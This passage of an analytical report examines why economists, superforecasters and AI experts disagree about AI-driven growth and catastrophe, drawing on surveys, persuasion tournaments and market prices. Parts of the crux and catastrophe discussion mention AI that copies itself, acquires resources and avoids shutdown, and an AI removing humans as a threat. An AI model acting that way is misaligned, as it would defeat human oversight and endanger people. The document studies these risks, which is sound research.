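The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, even though it paid $100 an hour. The team also tried to recruit Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of the final 69 were from that group. The economists who took part were younger, more European and less cited than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to responses from under-represented groups. This lowered one of their main results, economists' forecast of growth in the late 2040s if AI advances rapidly, from 4.0% to 3.5%, and that half a percentage point is as large as the whole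 effect Cowen expects AI to have on growth.

The survey respondents were not recruited as progress economists, and some may have no particular enthusiasm for progress. But most of the economists among them study growth and technological change, and people in the dispute cite their profession's forecasts of slow growth.

### Three futures, and what economists expect from them

Each respondent read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

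| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Autonomous labs with human assistants make rapid advances in solar cells | AI shrinks years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of one-day jobs | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
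| Robots | They can unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly | They can do it as fast as most people | They can assist in any home or factory in the world |

An ability counted only if AI could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, and regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use. The survey therefore separates capability from diffusion, unlike many published growth forecasts.

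Respondents gave the probability that, at the end of 2030, a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for the world. They then forecast growth and other outcomes, both taking everything into account and assuming each scenario. The table follows Karger and colleagues' usual practice of combining the industry and policy professionals as "AI experts".

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
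|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI in 2050, if progress is rapid | 62% | 60% | 33% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities a 61% chance, including 14% for the rapid scenario, close to the AI experts' 16%. They also expect about as much of the working day to involve AI as the AI experts do. But the AI experts' growth forecast for the rapid scenario is about 1.5 times the economists'.

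The figure for work hours is a crude measure of diffusion. An hour can count as assisted whether AI polishes a sentence or does nearly all the work, and work that AI does without any person adds no hours. The figure still suggests that the two groups differ less about whether people will use AI than about how that use will affect output. In the rapid scenario, the superforecasters expect about half as much use as the economists do, yet slightly more growth.

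Overall, the median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. That is the top of the range Cowen guesses, but it is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts for the late 2020s that Karger and colleagues compare it with. If AI progress is slow, the median economist expects 2.0% in both periods.

Annual growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario would make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. In that scenario, they also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by then, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, the highest share since the late 1930s. These are big changes, but the median economist's growth forecast is still slightly below the average of about 4% a year during the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973.

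In the simple task model, with an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 3.5% a year implies that machines take over about 2.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, or roughly 40% of them in 20 years. But in the rapid scenario, AI can do most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 for no more than a human's salary. Growth would therefore be this low only if businesses left a great deal of usable automation unused for a generation, or if other factors slowed growth substantially.

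The economists gave reasons of both kinds. In their written explanations, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Most of these reasons resemble Cowen's.

### Why their forecasts differ

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the forecasts comes from beliefs about AI and how much from beliefs about economics. Respondents had given a range as well as a best guess, so the researchers could fit a probability distribution to each person's answers. Combined into one distribution, the economists' forecasts of growth in the late 2020s have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers divided the variance, which is the square of that number,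 among four sources.

| Source of the variance in growth forecasts | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

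Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. An economist who knew exactly how good AI would be in 2030 would still be unsure about recessions, politics and adoption. Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement, and the second is more than 50 times as large as the fourth. Economists disagree about growth almost entirely because they disagree about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

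The last two rows add up to about 5%. Nearly all of that comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, though a summary quoted by Marginal Revolution attributes all of it to disagreement about capabilities.

The researchers had full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they merged slow and moderate progress into one category. This slightly understates the role of capabilities, because an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress appear to disagree about economics instead. But the median growth forecasts for those two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points in 2030, and a rough calculation suggests that the merger shifts just one or two percentage points of the variance from capabilities to economics.

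The 0.3% is so small because economists on average think rapid AI progress would raise growth in the late 2020s by only about one percentage point. They do disagree about capabilities. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth, which is very small compared with the effects of everything else that could happen to an economy.

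The share of the variance due to disagreement about capabilities depends on the square of that one-point effect. If the economists all believed that rapid progress would add about seven points to growth, and their other answers stayed the same, their disagreement about capabilities would matter as much as their disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues give a similar example with two hypothetical forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect growth of 2% or slightly more otherwise. In this example, disagreement about the scenarios' likelihood accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within them accounts for only 3%.

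Beliefs about AI capabilities hardly affect these economists' growth forecasts because they think even very capable AI would change growth only a little. So the result can't show that such beliefs are unimportant in general.

Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress could explain a good deal of the variance in estimates of catastrophe risk, even if it explains only 0.3% of the variance in growth forecasts. Suppose two economists both think that rapid progress carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that slower progress carries none, but one gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance and the other gives it 20%. Their estimates of the total risk would be 0.67% and 2%, a threefold difference, although their growth forecasts would be almost the same.

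### Do economists just underrate AI?

Even economists who accept the rapid scenario forecast much lower growth than people who expect explosive growth, and no group's median is close to the roughly 30% growth that some of the literature discusses. Economists' failure to understand how good AI will get, which people who expect explosive growth often suspect, therefore can't fully explain the gap.

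Responses from a second group make the suspicion look even weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts. In February 2026, it asked them a shorter version of the same questions.

| LEAP respondents | Median probability of rapid progress | Median growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 4.0% |
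| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.4% |
| General public | 20% | 5.0% |

The economists were, if anything, more optimistic than the computer scientists about AI's prospects. They gave the rapid scenario a higher chance, but expected less growth from it.

LEAP's economists also gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the 10% in the main survey, but both groups forecast the same 2.5% growth for the late 2020s. LEAP's economists answered later on average, so opinion may have shifted as AI improved, but the two surveys asked different people, so comparing the medians can't show whether anyone changed their mind. In the main survey, economists who gave rapid progress an above-average probability tended to forecast slightly higher growth than the rest, though the two groups' forecasts overlapped a lot.

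Tom Cunningham, an economist who gathered forecasts of AI's economic effects in October 2025, had taken the opposite view. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast capabilities would improve, and much less over how fast AI would spread or how well it could replace human services.

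Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth seem far apart. Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while other economists have reviewed models in which growth explodes. Karger and colleagues accept that these views can partly be reconciled, because the economists agree on much of the theory but apply it to very different kinds of AI. O'Neill and colleagues explain the gap the same way.

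I think both readings could be right about different people.

Cunningham compared forecasters who had each chosen their own assumptions about AI, some of whom work in the industry and expect far more growth than any median in the survey. Karger and colleagues had everyone make the same assumptions about AI, but they concede that their sample may leave out the people with the most extreme views. They also cap growth in the pooled distributions at 10% a year to stop a few answers from dominating, so a forecast of 30% counts the same as one of 10%. The cap has little effect on the economists' results, since their pooled distribution reaches only 8.4% at its 90th percentile in the rapid scenario for 2050, but it affects the AI experts' results more, because a quarter of them put their best guess for that scenario at 10% or higher.

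The dispute among progress economists includes those extremes. The survey helps explain why one economist forecasts 2% growth and another 3.5%, much more than why Cowen forecasts 2.5% and Amodei 10% or more. Cowen does fit its main finding well, since he accepts the projected AI capabilities and still expects little growth.

Karger and colleagues also worry that their respondents kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates. The forecasting page showed a prominent chart of historical growth next to the question, and people who see past growth of around 2% or 3% may be reluctant to forecast 15%. That would lower everyone's forecasts, including those for the rapid scenario, and could make the views of economists and AI experts look more alike than they are.

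Another difficulty is that each scenario combines mental work with robotics. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues find this reassuring, because people who all depart from the text in the same direction are still picturing roughly the same thing. That helps to identify the sources of disagreement, but it doesn't show that respondents were forecasting growth under the scenario as written. If many economists left out the robots, then 3.5% is their forecast for a weaker kind of AI than the scenario describes, and the enthusiasts' suspicion is partly right. Bayesian Investor's forecast of 30% growth, by contrast, depends mainly on robots that can do general physical work.

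### What the answers imply about catastrophe

Karger and colleagues do not report a probability of catastrophe. The subject does come up in the written explanations, mostly when economists discuss 2050 in the rapid scenario. One economist feared that capabilities would advance faster than the means to control them and that "humanity could lose control", with possible results including large-scale conflict or the misuse of bioweapons. The same economist concluded that destroying most of human civilization would reduce GDP growth to zero.

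The instructions also covered extinction. Respondents who thought the wealth inequality question might become invalid, "for example, if humans go extinct", had to enter 0% for the corresponding percentile. For life satisfaction, they had to enter zero. Respondents gave only a median, or a median and two other percentiles, so a small risk of extinction, such as 5%, would not show up in their answers.

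A large risk of extinction should, however, be visible in the forecasts of labour force participation, because respondents had to enter 0% for any percentile at which the population would be zero. An economist who thought that rapid progress carried more than a 10% risk of human extinction by 2050 would have to enter 0% as their 10th percentile. The median economist entered 45.5%, and about three-quarters entered at least 40%. If they followed the instructions, most of these economists put the risk of extinction by 2050 below 10%, even assuming that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030.

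This is the closest the survey comes to estimating conditional risk, but it gives only an upper limit, so it can't distinguish a 9% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. It also misses a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive and working, and an eight-hour questionnaire about GDP may not prompt anyone to think about extinction. Low answers are just as hard to interpret. A quarter of the superforecasters put their 10th percentile for this scenario at 15% or lower, and they could have had in mind either extinction or machines doing nearly all the work while people enjoy their leisure.

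### People who agree about growth and not about policy

The survey contains some evidence about values, though on jobs and welfare rather than AI safety. Respondents considered six policies, from retraining to a federal job guarantee. The public's forecasts of growth and employment were close to the economists', but 57% of the public supported the job guarantee and only 14% of the economists did. The economists expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies, so their low support wasn't due to doubts that it would put people to work.

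Retraining had the most support among the economists, at 72%. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, they expected it to add about 2.76 million people to the labour force if AI advances rapidly. Fifty-six per cent supported a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the government would spend 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI research and infrastructure.

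That last number is hard to interpret without knowing how the same people see the danger. A supporter might think the risk is negligible, or that it is serious and America should get there first. The answers do show that people with nearly the same expectations about growth can want quite different policies.

### The survey that would settle more of this

Surveys of AI researchers usually start with timing. AI Impacts runs the best-known one, and in the edition that Karger and colleagues cite, 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task. To test whether beliefs about speed explain fear of catastrophe, one would have to compare each person's date with the same person's estimate of the risk, which isn't possible from the median alone.

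Even a strong correlation between expecting fast AI-driven growth and fearing AI catastrophe wouldn't show that the first belief causes the second. People who find AI alarming may come to expect it sooner, and people who spend their days with AI researchers may pick up both beliefs from them. Karger and colleagues' data can't be used to test for the correlation, because they cover capability, growth and policy but include no direct measure of risk or moral outlook.

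A survey of progress economists and their critics could borrow the scenarios and add a few questions:

1. What is the probability of catastrophe by 2050 in each scenario?
2. How would that probability change if the same capabilities arrived ten years later, or if businesses adopted them half as fast?
3. If capabilities stayed the same but growth was 3% instead of 20%, would the danger be any smaller?
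4. How much economic growth would you give up to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point?
5. How much worse is the death of everyone than the death of 10% of the population, and how much do people who aren't born yet count?

Most surveys would miss the third question, because people usually assume that growth and capability rise together. Someone in Cowen's position might say that growth makes no difference, which would mean that his forecast of 2.5% growth isn't why he is calm. The last two questions concern values.

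With those answers, researchers could divide up the disagreement about catastrophe as Karger and colleagues divide up the disagreement about growth. They would need only about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between beliefs about speed and beliefs about risk. They would learn more by repeating the survey a year or two later, because they could see whether people who come to expect faster AI also become more worried.

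## Experiments in persuasion: what happens when the two sides must understand each other

If people disagree about AI catastrophe because they expect AI-driven growth to happen at different speeds, good arguments about that speed should bring their estimates of the danger closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments that come close to testing this. In both, people who disagreed about AI had weeks or months to persuade each other, and they forecast economic growth as well as catastrophe.

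### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts in AI or other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion, and the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so participants also earned rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave each side a reason to understand the other.

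One question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster's probability fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%.

| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth above 15% in some year | 2.5% | 25% | 10 |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
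| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The AI experts gave explosive growth ten times the chance that the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times the chance, which is the pattern the speed explanation predicts. But with only two groups, any two beliefs on which they differ will be correlated, so the table can't show that one causes the other. The gap was widest for AI, but the experts also gave higher estimates for extinction from biological threats and from nuclear war, and beliefs about the speed of AI can't explain the difference on nuclear war.

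The groups often agreed about AI in the short run. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Their record so far is therefore little help in deciding whom to trust about 2100.

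The rewards for understanding the other side didn't work perfectly. People who were very worried about AI overestimated how much worry everyone else would express in long-range forecasts. Their own forecasts were also especially extreme for the distant future, but not for the next few years, where they would soon find out if they were wrong.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Some readers of the results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk and had too little time to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023.

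The team chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also chose 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. It found many of the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The team did not seek out progress economists for either group.

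The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group a median of 31, with individual totals ranging from 25 to 100. They argued on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, in which each had to summarize the other's views. The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side did.

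Trying to understand each other did little to change the two sides' estimates. The median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence came partly from the news, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4.

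"Existential catastrophe" was defined narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control that left billions of people alive wouldn't count. But the groups' medians were still 1% and 32% when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, so their disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people would survive.

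### They agree that powerful AI is coming

The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its chance of arrival gives a conditional risk of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Practically the whole gap between their estimates of catastrophe comes from this difference in conditional risk. Economists and AI experts in the 2026 survey likewise agreed more about AI's capabilities than about their effects.

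The two sides disagreed partly about the goals such an AI would have. The sceptics thought that dangerous goals were possible but saw no good reason to expect them. One pointed out that nobody tries to exterminate the cockroaches that live nowhere near people. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to remove them as a potential threat, or to kill them as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. People could have this argument about motives whether they expected AI to arrive in 2030 or 2090.

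Speed could still affect the conditional risk, because the sceptics expect a long wait between powerful AI and AI that could overpower people. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

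The sceptics' reasons for this delay, such as tasks that still need people and robots that lag behind software, closely resemble those that economists give for slow growth. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, for reasons such as its cost or deliberate human decisions. The concerned group put that chance at 4%. Expecting AI to spread slowly therefore seems to make some of the sceptics less worried about this century.

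### Explosive growth as a crux

The question that most directly tested beliefs about growth was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median sceptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 43%. The highest answer among the sceptics was 11.2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%, so you could tell which group each of the 22 participants belonged to from this forecast alone.

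Participants also estimated the risk of catastrophe if such growth happened, and the researchers worked out what those answers implied if it didn't.

| Median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| If world growth exceeds 15% in some year by 2070 | 0.5% | 26% |
| If it doesn't | 0.1% | 19.75% |

If the median sceptic were certain that explosive growth was coming, their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe would be five times as high, but still only a fiftieth of the concerned group's.

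A rough calculation from these figures shows that the two groups' large disagreement about growth accounts for little of their disagreement about catastrophe. Weighting the two rows by each group's own chance of explosive growth gives a risk of about 0.11% for the sceptics and 22% for the concerned group, a ratio of about 200. If the sceptics changed only their chance of explosive growth, adopting the concerned group's 43%, their risk would rise to 0.27%, and the ratio would still be about 80. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2%, their risk would fall only to 20%. Medians from different people don't combine exactly, but the remaining gap is so large that this hardly matters.

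The 22 participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a bad sign. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Six of the eight who thought it would lower the risk were in the concerned group. One of them explained that a year of 15% growth would mean people had built extremely capable AI and survived it. For someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon after it becomes powerful enough, a long boom is good news because people must stay alive and in control for it to continue.

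Learning that growth would be more moderate, averaging at least 4% a year in the United States from 2023 to 2030, would not have changed the median participant's view of catastrophe in either group. That rate is roughly the lower end of Moll and Imas's baseline. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the danger, or thought 4% wasn't especially surprising. Economists argue a great deal about whether growth will be 2% or 4%, but settling that argument wouldn't have changed these forecasters' views of catastrophe.

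### What would change their minds

The two groups and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and tested the most promising ones. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how risky AI would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how much closer each pair of opponents should expect their views to be once they knew whether the event had happened. In the last column below, a negative number means this knowledge would push the typical pair further apart.

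| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Sceptics' risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.0% | 25% | 5.4% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 0.21% | 30% | 1.6% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold in a month | 0.30% | 32% | 1.4% |
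| US growth averages 4% or more | 0.10% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10% | 2% | −2.0% |
| World growth exceeds 15% in a year (by 2070) | 0.50% | 26% | −5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.10% | 6% | −10.3% |

Of the cruxes that participants agreed how to interpret, the best was whether METR (an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar body would find that AI could survive and spread on its own. For one typical pair, the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the narrowing comes from the possibility that the testers find no such abilities, which would make the concerned group a little less worried. If the testers did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

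The small numbers could arise even if the sceptics were open to changing their minds. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than 0.1%. A single question about the next few years was also unlikely to settle a dispute about the rest of the century.

It's also unclear how much weight to give answers to questions like these. One question was about the risk of existential catastrophe if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The median estimate among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when the researchers asked for about an hour's thought. If people's answers can halve with more reflection, the exact order of the cruxes means very little. The finding that almost none of the cruxes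 closed much of the gap is probably more reliable.

### Over a thousand years

The two groups' answers were much closer when a survey asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction falling below four out of ten.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
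|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years. This finding looks like excellent evidence for the speed explanation, since both groups seem to expect similar trouble at different times.

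But most of the convergence comes from counting a wider range of outcomes. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it is less than five times as high. Changing the definition therefore shrinks the ratio by a factor of about 36, and extending the period to a thousand years shrinks it by a further factor of about 3.5.

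The longer horizon matters, but less than the headline figures of 30% and 40% suggest. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because AI would have had time to become powerful, go wrong and kill everyone. He is clearly calm because he expects slow change. But a good part of the sceptics' 30% may refer to worlds of miserable people, which this report doesn't count as AI catastrophes. Many participants also stressed that they had little confidence in long-range forecasts, and nobody has a record of accuracy over centuries.

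### Starting beliefs, loyalty and values

Matt Clancy, who argued the slower side in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, returned to the disagreement in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). He counts himself among the sceptics and admits that neither side has had much luck persuading the other. He thinks this is because the arguments are weak evidence about something that has never happened, so people stay close to their starting beliefs. On this view, the important differences are in those starting beliefs rather than in what people believe about AI.

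Under Bayes' rule, two people can respond correctly to the same argument and still disagree. Suppose a superforecaster gives explosive growth a 2.5% chance and an AI expert gives it 25%. They hear an argument that both consider twice as likely to come up if explosive growth is on its way than if it isn't. The superforecaster should move to 4.9% and the expert to 40%. To bring the superforecaster up to the expert's original 25%, the argument would have to be 13 times as likely to come up if explosive growth is on its way, and few arguments about the economy of 2080 are that strong.

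The tournament only partly fits this explanation. If both groups had judged the arguments alike, their forecasts should have moved in the same direction. But the superforecasters halved their estimate of the probability of explosive growth, while the AI experts stayed at 25%. If the experts had found the arguments as strong as the superforecasters did, their estimate would have fallen to about 14%. So the groups probably disagreed about how good the arguments were, as well as about how likely explosive growth was before they heard them.

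Rosenberg and colleagues found the same thing in the follow-up. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, but the concerned group gave those arguments more weight. The two groups also started from different facts about the past. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that many large animals went extinct after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

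One concerned participant said the two sides also differ in what they treat as the default. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. If either list has five items and each has an even chance, all five happen only about 3% of the time. The sceptic would therefore put the risk of extinction at about 3%, and the concerned participant would put it at about 97%.

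A starting belief that the world changes slowly is a belief about speed, but it is much broader than a forecast about AI. It could lower someone's forecasts of both explosive growth and extinction, making the two correlated without either causing the other. This would explain why the groups differed so sharply on both questions, and why changing the growth forecast alone changes the estimate of risk so little.

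Group loyalty could produce a similar stalemate. The most informative near-term question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic's view wouldn't change if alignment researchers changed their minds. The researchers who ran the study doubt that this is mere deference and think it more likely that people expect those they trust to change their minds for good reasons. But the study can't rule out loyalty, because the two groups came from different communities, and people in the same community share friends and employers as well as ideas about evidence.

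It didn't measure moral values either, but several comments suggest that values weren't the main obstacle. Some sceptics called a 1% risk high and described themselves as concerned about AI. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. These sceptics seem to care about extinction much as their opponents do, but think it much less likely.

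All these forecasts date from 2022 and 2023, before anyone had used today's AI systems. The sceptics said that they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and the Hugging Face hack has since provided one, which makes it possible to test Clancy's explanation. If the arguments failed because they were weak evidence, episodes like the hack should move the sceptics more than eight weeks of discussion did. If loyalty was the obstacle, the sceptics should mostly find reasons to dismiss the new evidence.

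## Markets and public bets

Tyler Cowen thinks people's investments show what they believe about AI better than their forecasts do. He says that if investors expected either a rapid transformation or a disaster, share and bond prices should show it, and he sees no sign that they do. He also says that if people who worry about AI meant what they said, they would own investments that pay off when things go badly, and that few of them own such investments.

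### Cowen's challenge

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen challenged people worried about AI to act on the second claim by buying put options. A put is the right to sell shares at a fixed price before a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary investments.

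The writer Tom Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. In the less likely case that AI kills everyone, he said, the bet would be pointless. Cowen replied that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when put options would pay off and people would still be alive to collect. He suspects that people worried about AI don't buy them because they don't really expect things to be that bad.

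This is a reasonable reply to someone who, like Christiano, expects plenty of warning. It doesn't work against Yudkowsky, who expects the economy to look normal until the end. Even with some warning, the puts may be a poor buy. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over 20 years, and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a stock-market crash. The chance of such a crash is then about 0.25% a year, so a one-year put would have to pay about 400 times its price to break even on AI alone. The put would also pay out in ordinary crashes, but its price already reflects those. People buy fire insurance at an expected loss because they need money more after a fire, but it isn't clear that they would need it more shortly before an AI catastrophe. So I don't think owning no puts shows that a person's 10% estimate is insincere. Owning none would be harder to explain for someone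 who claimed 80% and expected a crash first.

Yglesias gave a different answer in September. The investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI is mostly to buy. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend call options on index funds, which pay only if the whole market rises a lot. Worriers and enthusiasts both predict rapid gains in capability, and for an investor that prediction matters more than the chance of extinction. The opposite investment view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their position is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

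Cowen had already dismissed answers of this kind. He wrote that buying shares is an easy bet because someone who is totally wrong about AI can still earn a normal return. That objection is fair for Nvidia shares but less so for the call options, whose buyers lose everything they paid if the market does only moderately well.

Share portfolios also reveal little about fear of extinction for a more basic reason. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the futures in which money is still worth something. If everyone dies, shares and bonds are equally useless. So two people who agree about the boom but disagree about sudden extinction should split their savings between shares and bonds in roughly the same way, though they should save different amounts.

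High prices for AI shares needn't mean optimism either. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes investors who buy AI shares because they are afraid of losing their income to AI. In the example, total consumption jumps by 50% but the typical household's falls by a quarter. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at roughly twice the price of other shares, relative to their dividends. A risk of extinction narrows the gap, since the shares are no help then. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, designed the model, and AI agents wrote most of the paper, so it's best treated as an illustration.)

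The podcaster Shapira has argued that even a "doomer" can justify today's share prices, at about 20 times yearly profits. If a company pays out all its profits, its shares should cost 1/(*R* + δ − *G*) times those profits, where *R* is the return investors require, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and *G* is the growth rate of profits. An ordinary investor might set *R* at 7%, δ at 0% and *G* at 2%, which gives 20. Someone who expects both rapid growth and a high risk of extinction might use 7%, 10% and 12%, which also gives 20.

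But the second investor probably wouldn't accept 7%. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they should require a higher return, and interest rates should rise. Shapira concedes Cowen's point about interest rates.

### Boom and doom in interest rates

The interest-rate argument comes from three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors can know.) Cowen excerpted it that January in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). It rests on a standard rule in economics, which with extinction written separately is

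r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The curvature γ is the same as in Jones's model and measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who expect to be richer later or to die soon want to spend more now and save less, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

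The table uses an impatience of 1% and a curvature of 1.

| What investors expect | Calculation | Interest rate after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 1 + 2 | 3% |
| 10% growth, no risk of extinction | 1 + 10 | 11% |
| 2% growth, 2% yearly risk of extinction | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5% |

We therefore can't infer from a high rate whether investors expect a boom or a disaster. The 5% in the last row would also result from 4% growth, the low end of Moll and Imas's baseline, with no risk.

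A low interest rate seems more informative than a high one, because it should count against both rapid AI-driven growth and AI catastrophe. Chow and colleagues noted that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. So low rates count against rapid change only if investors have thought about it.

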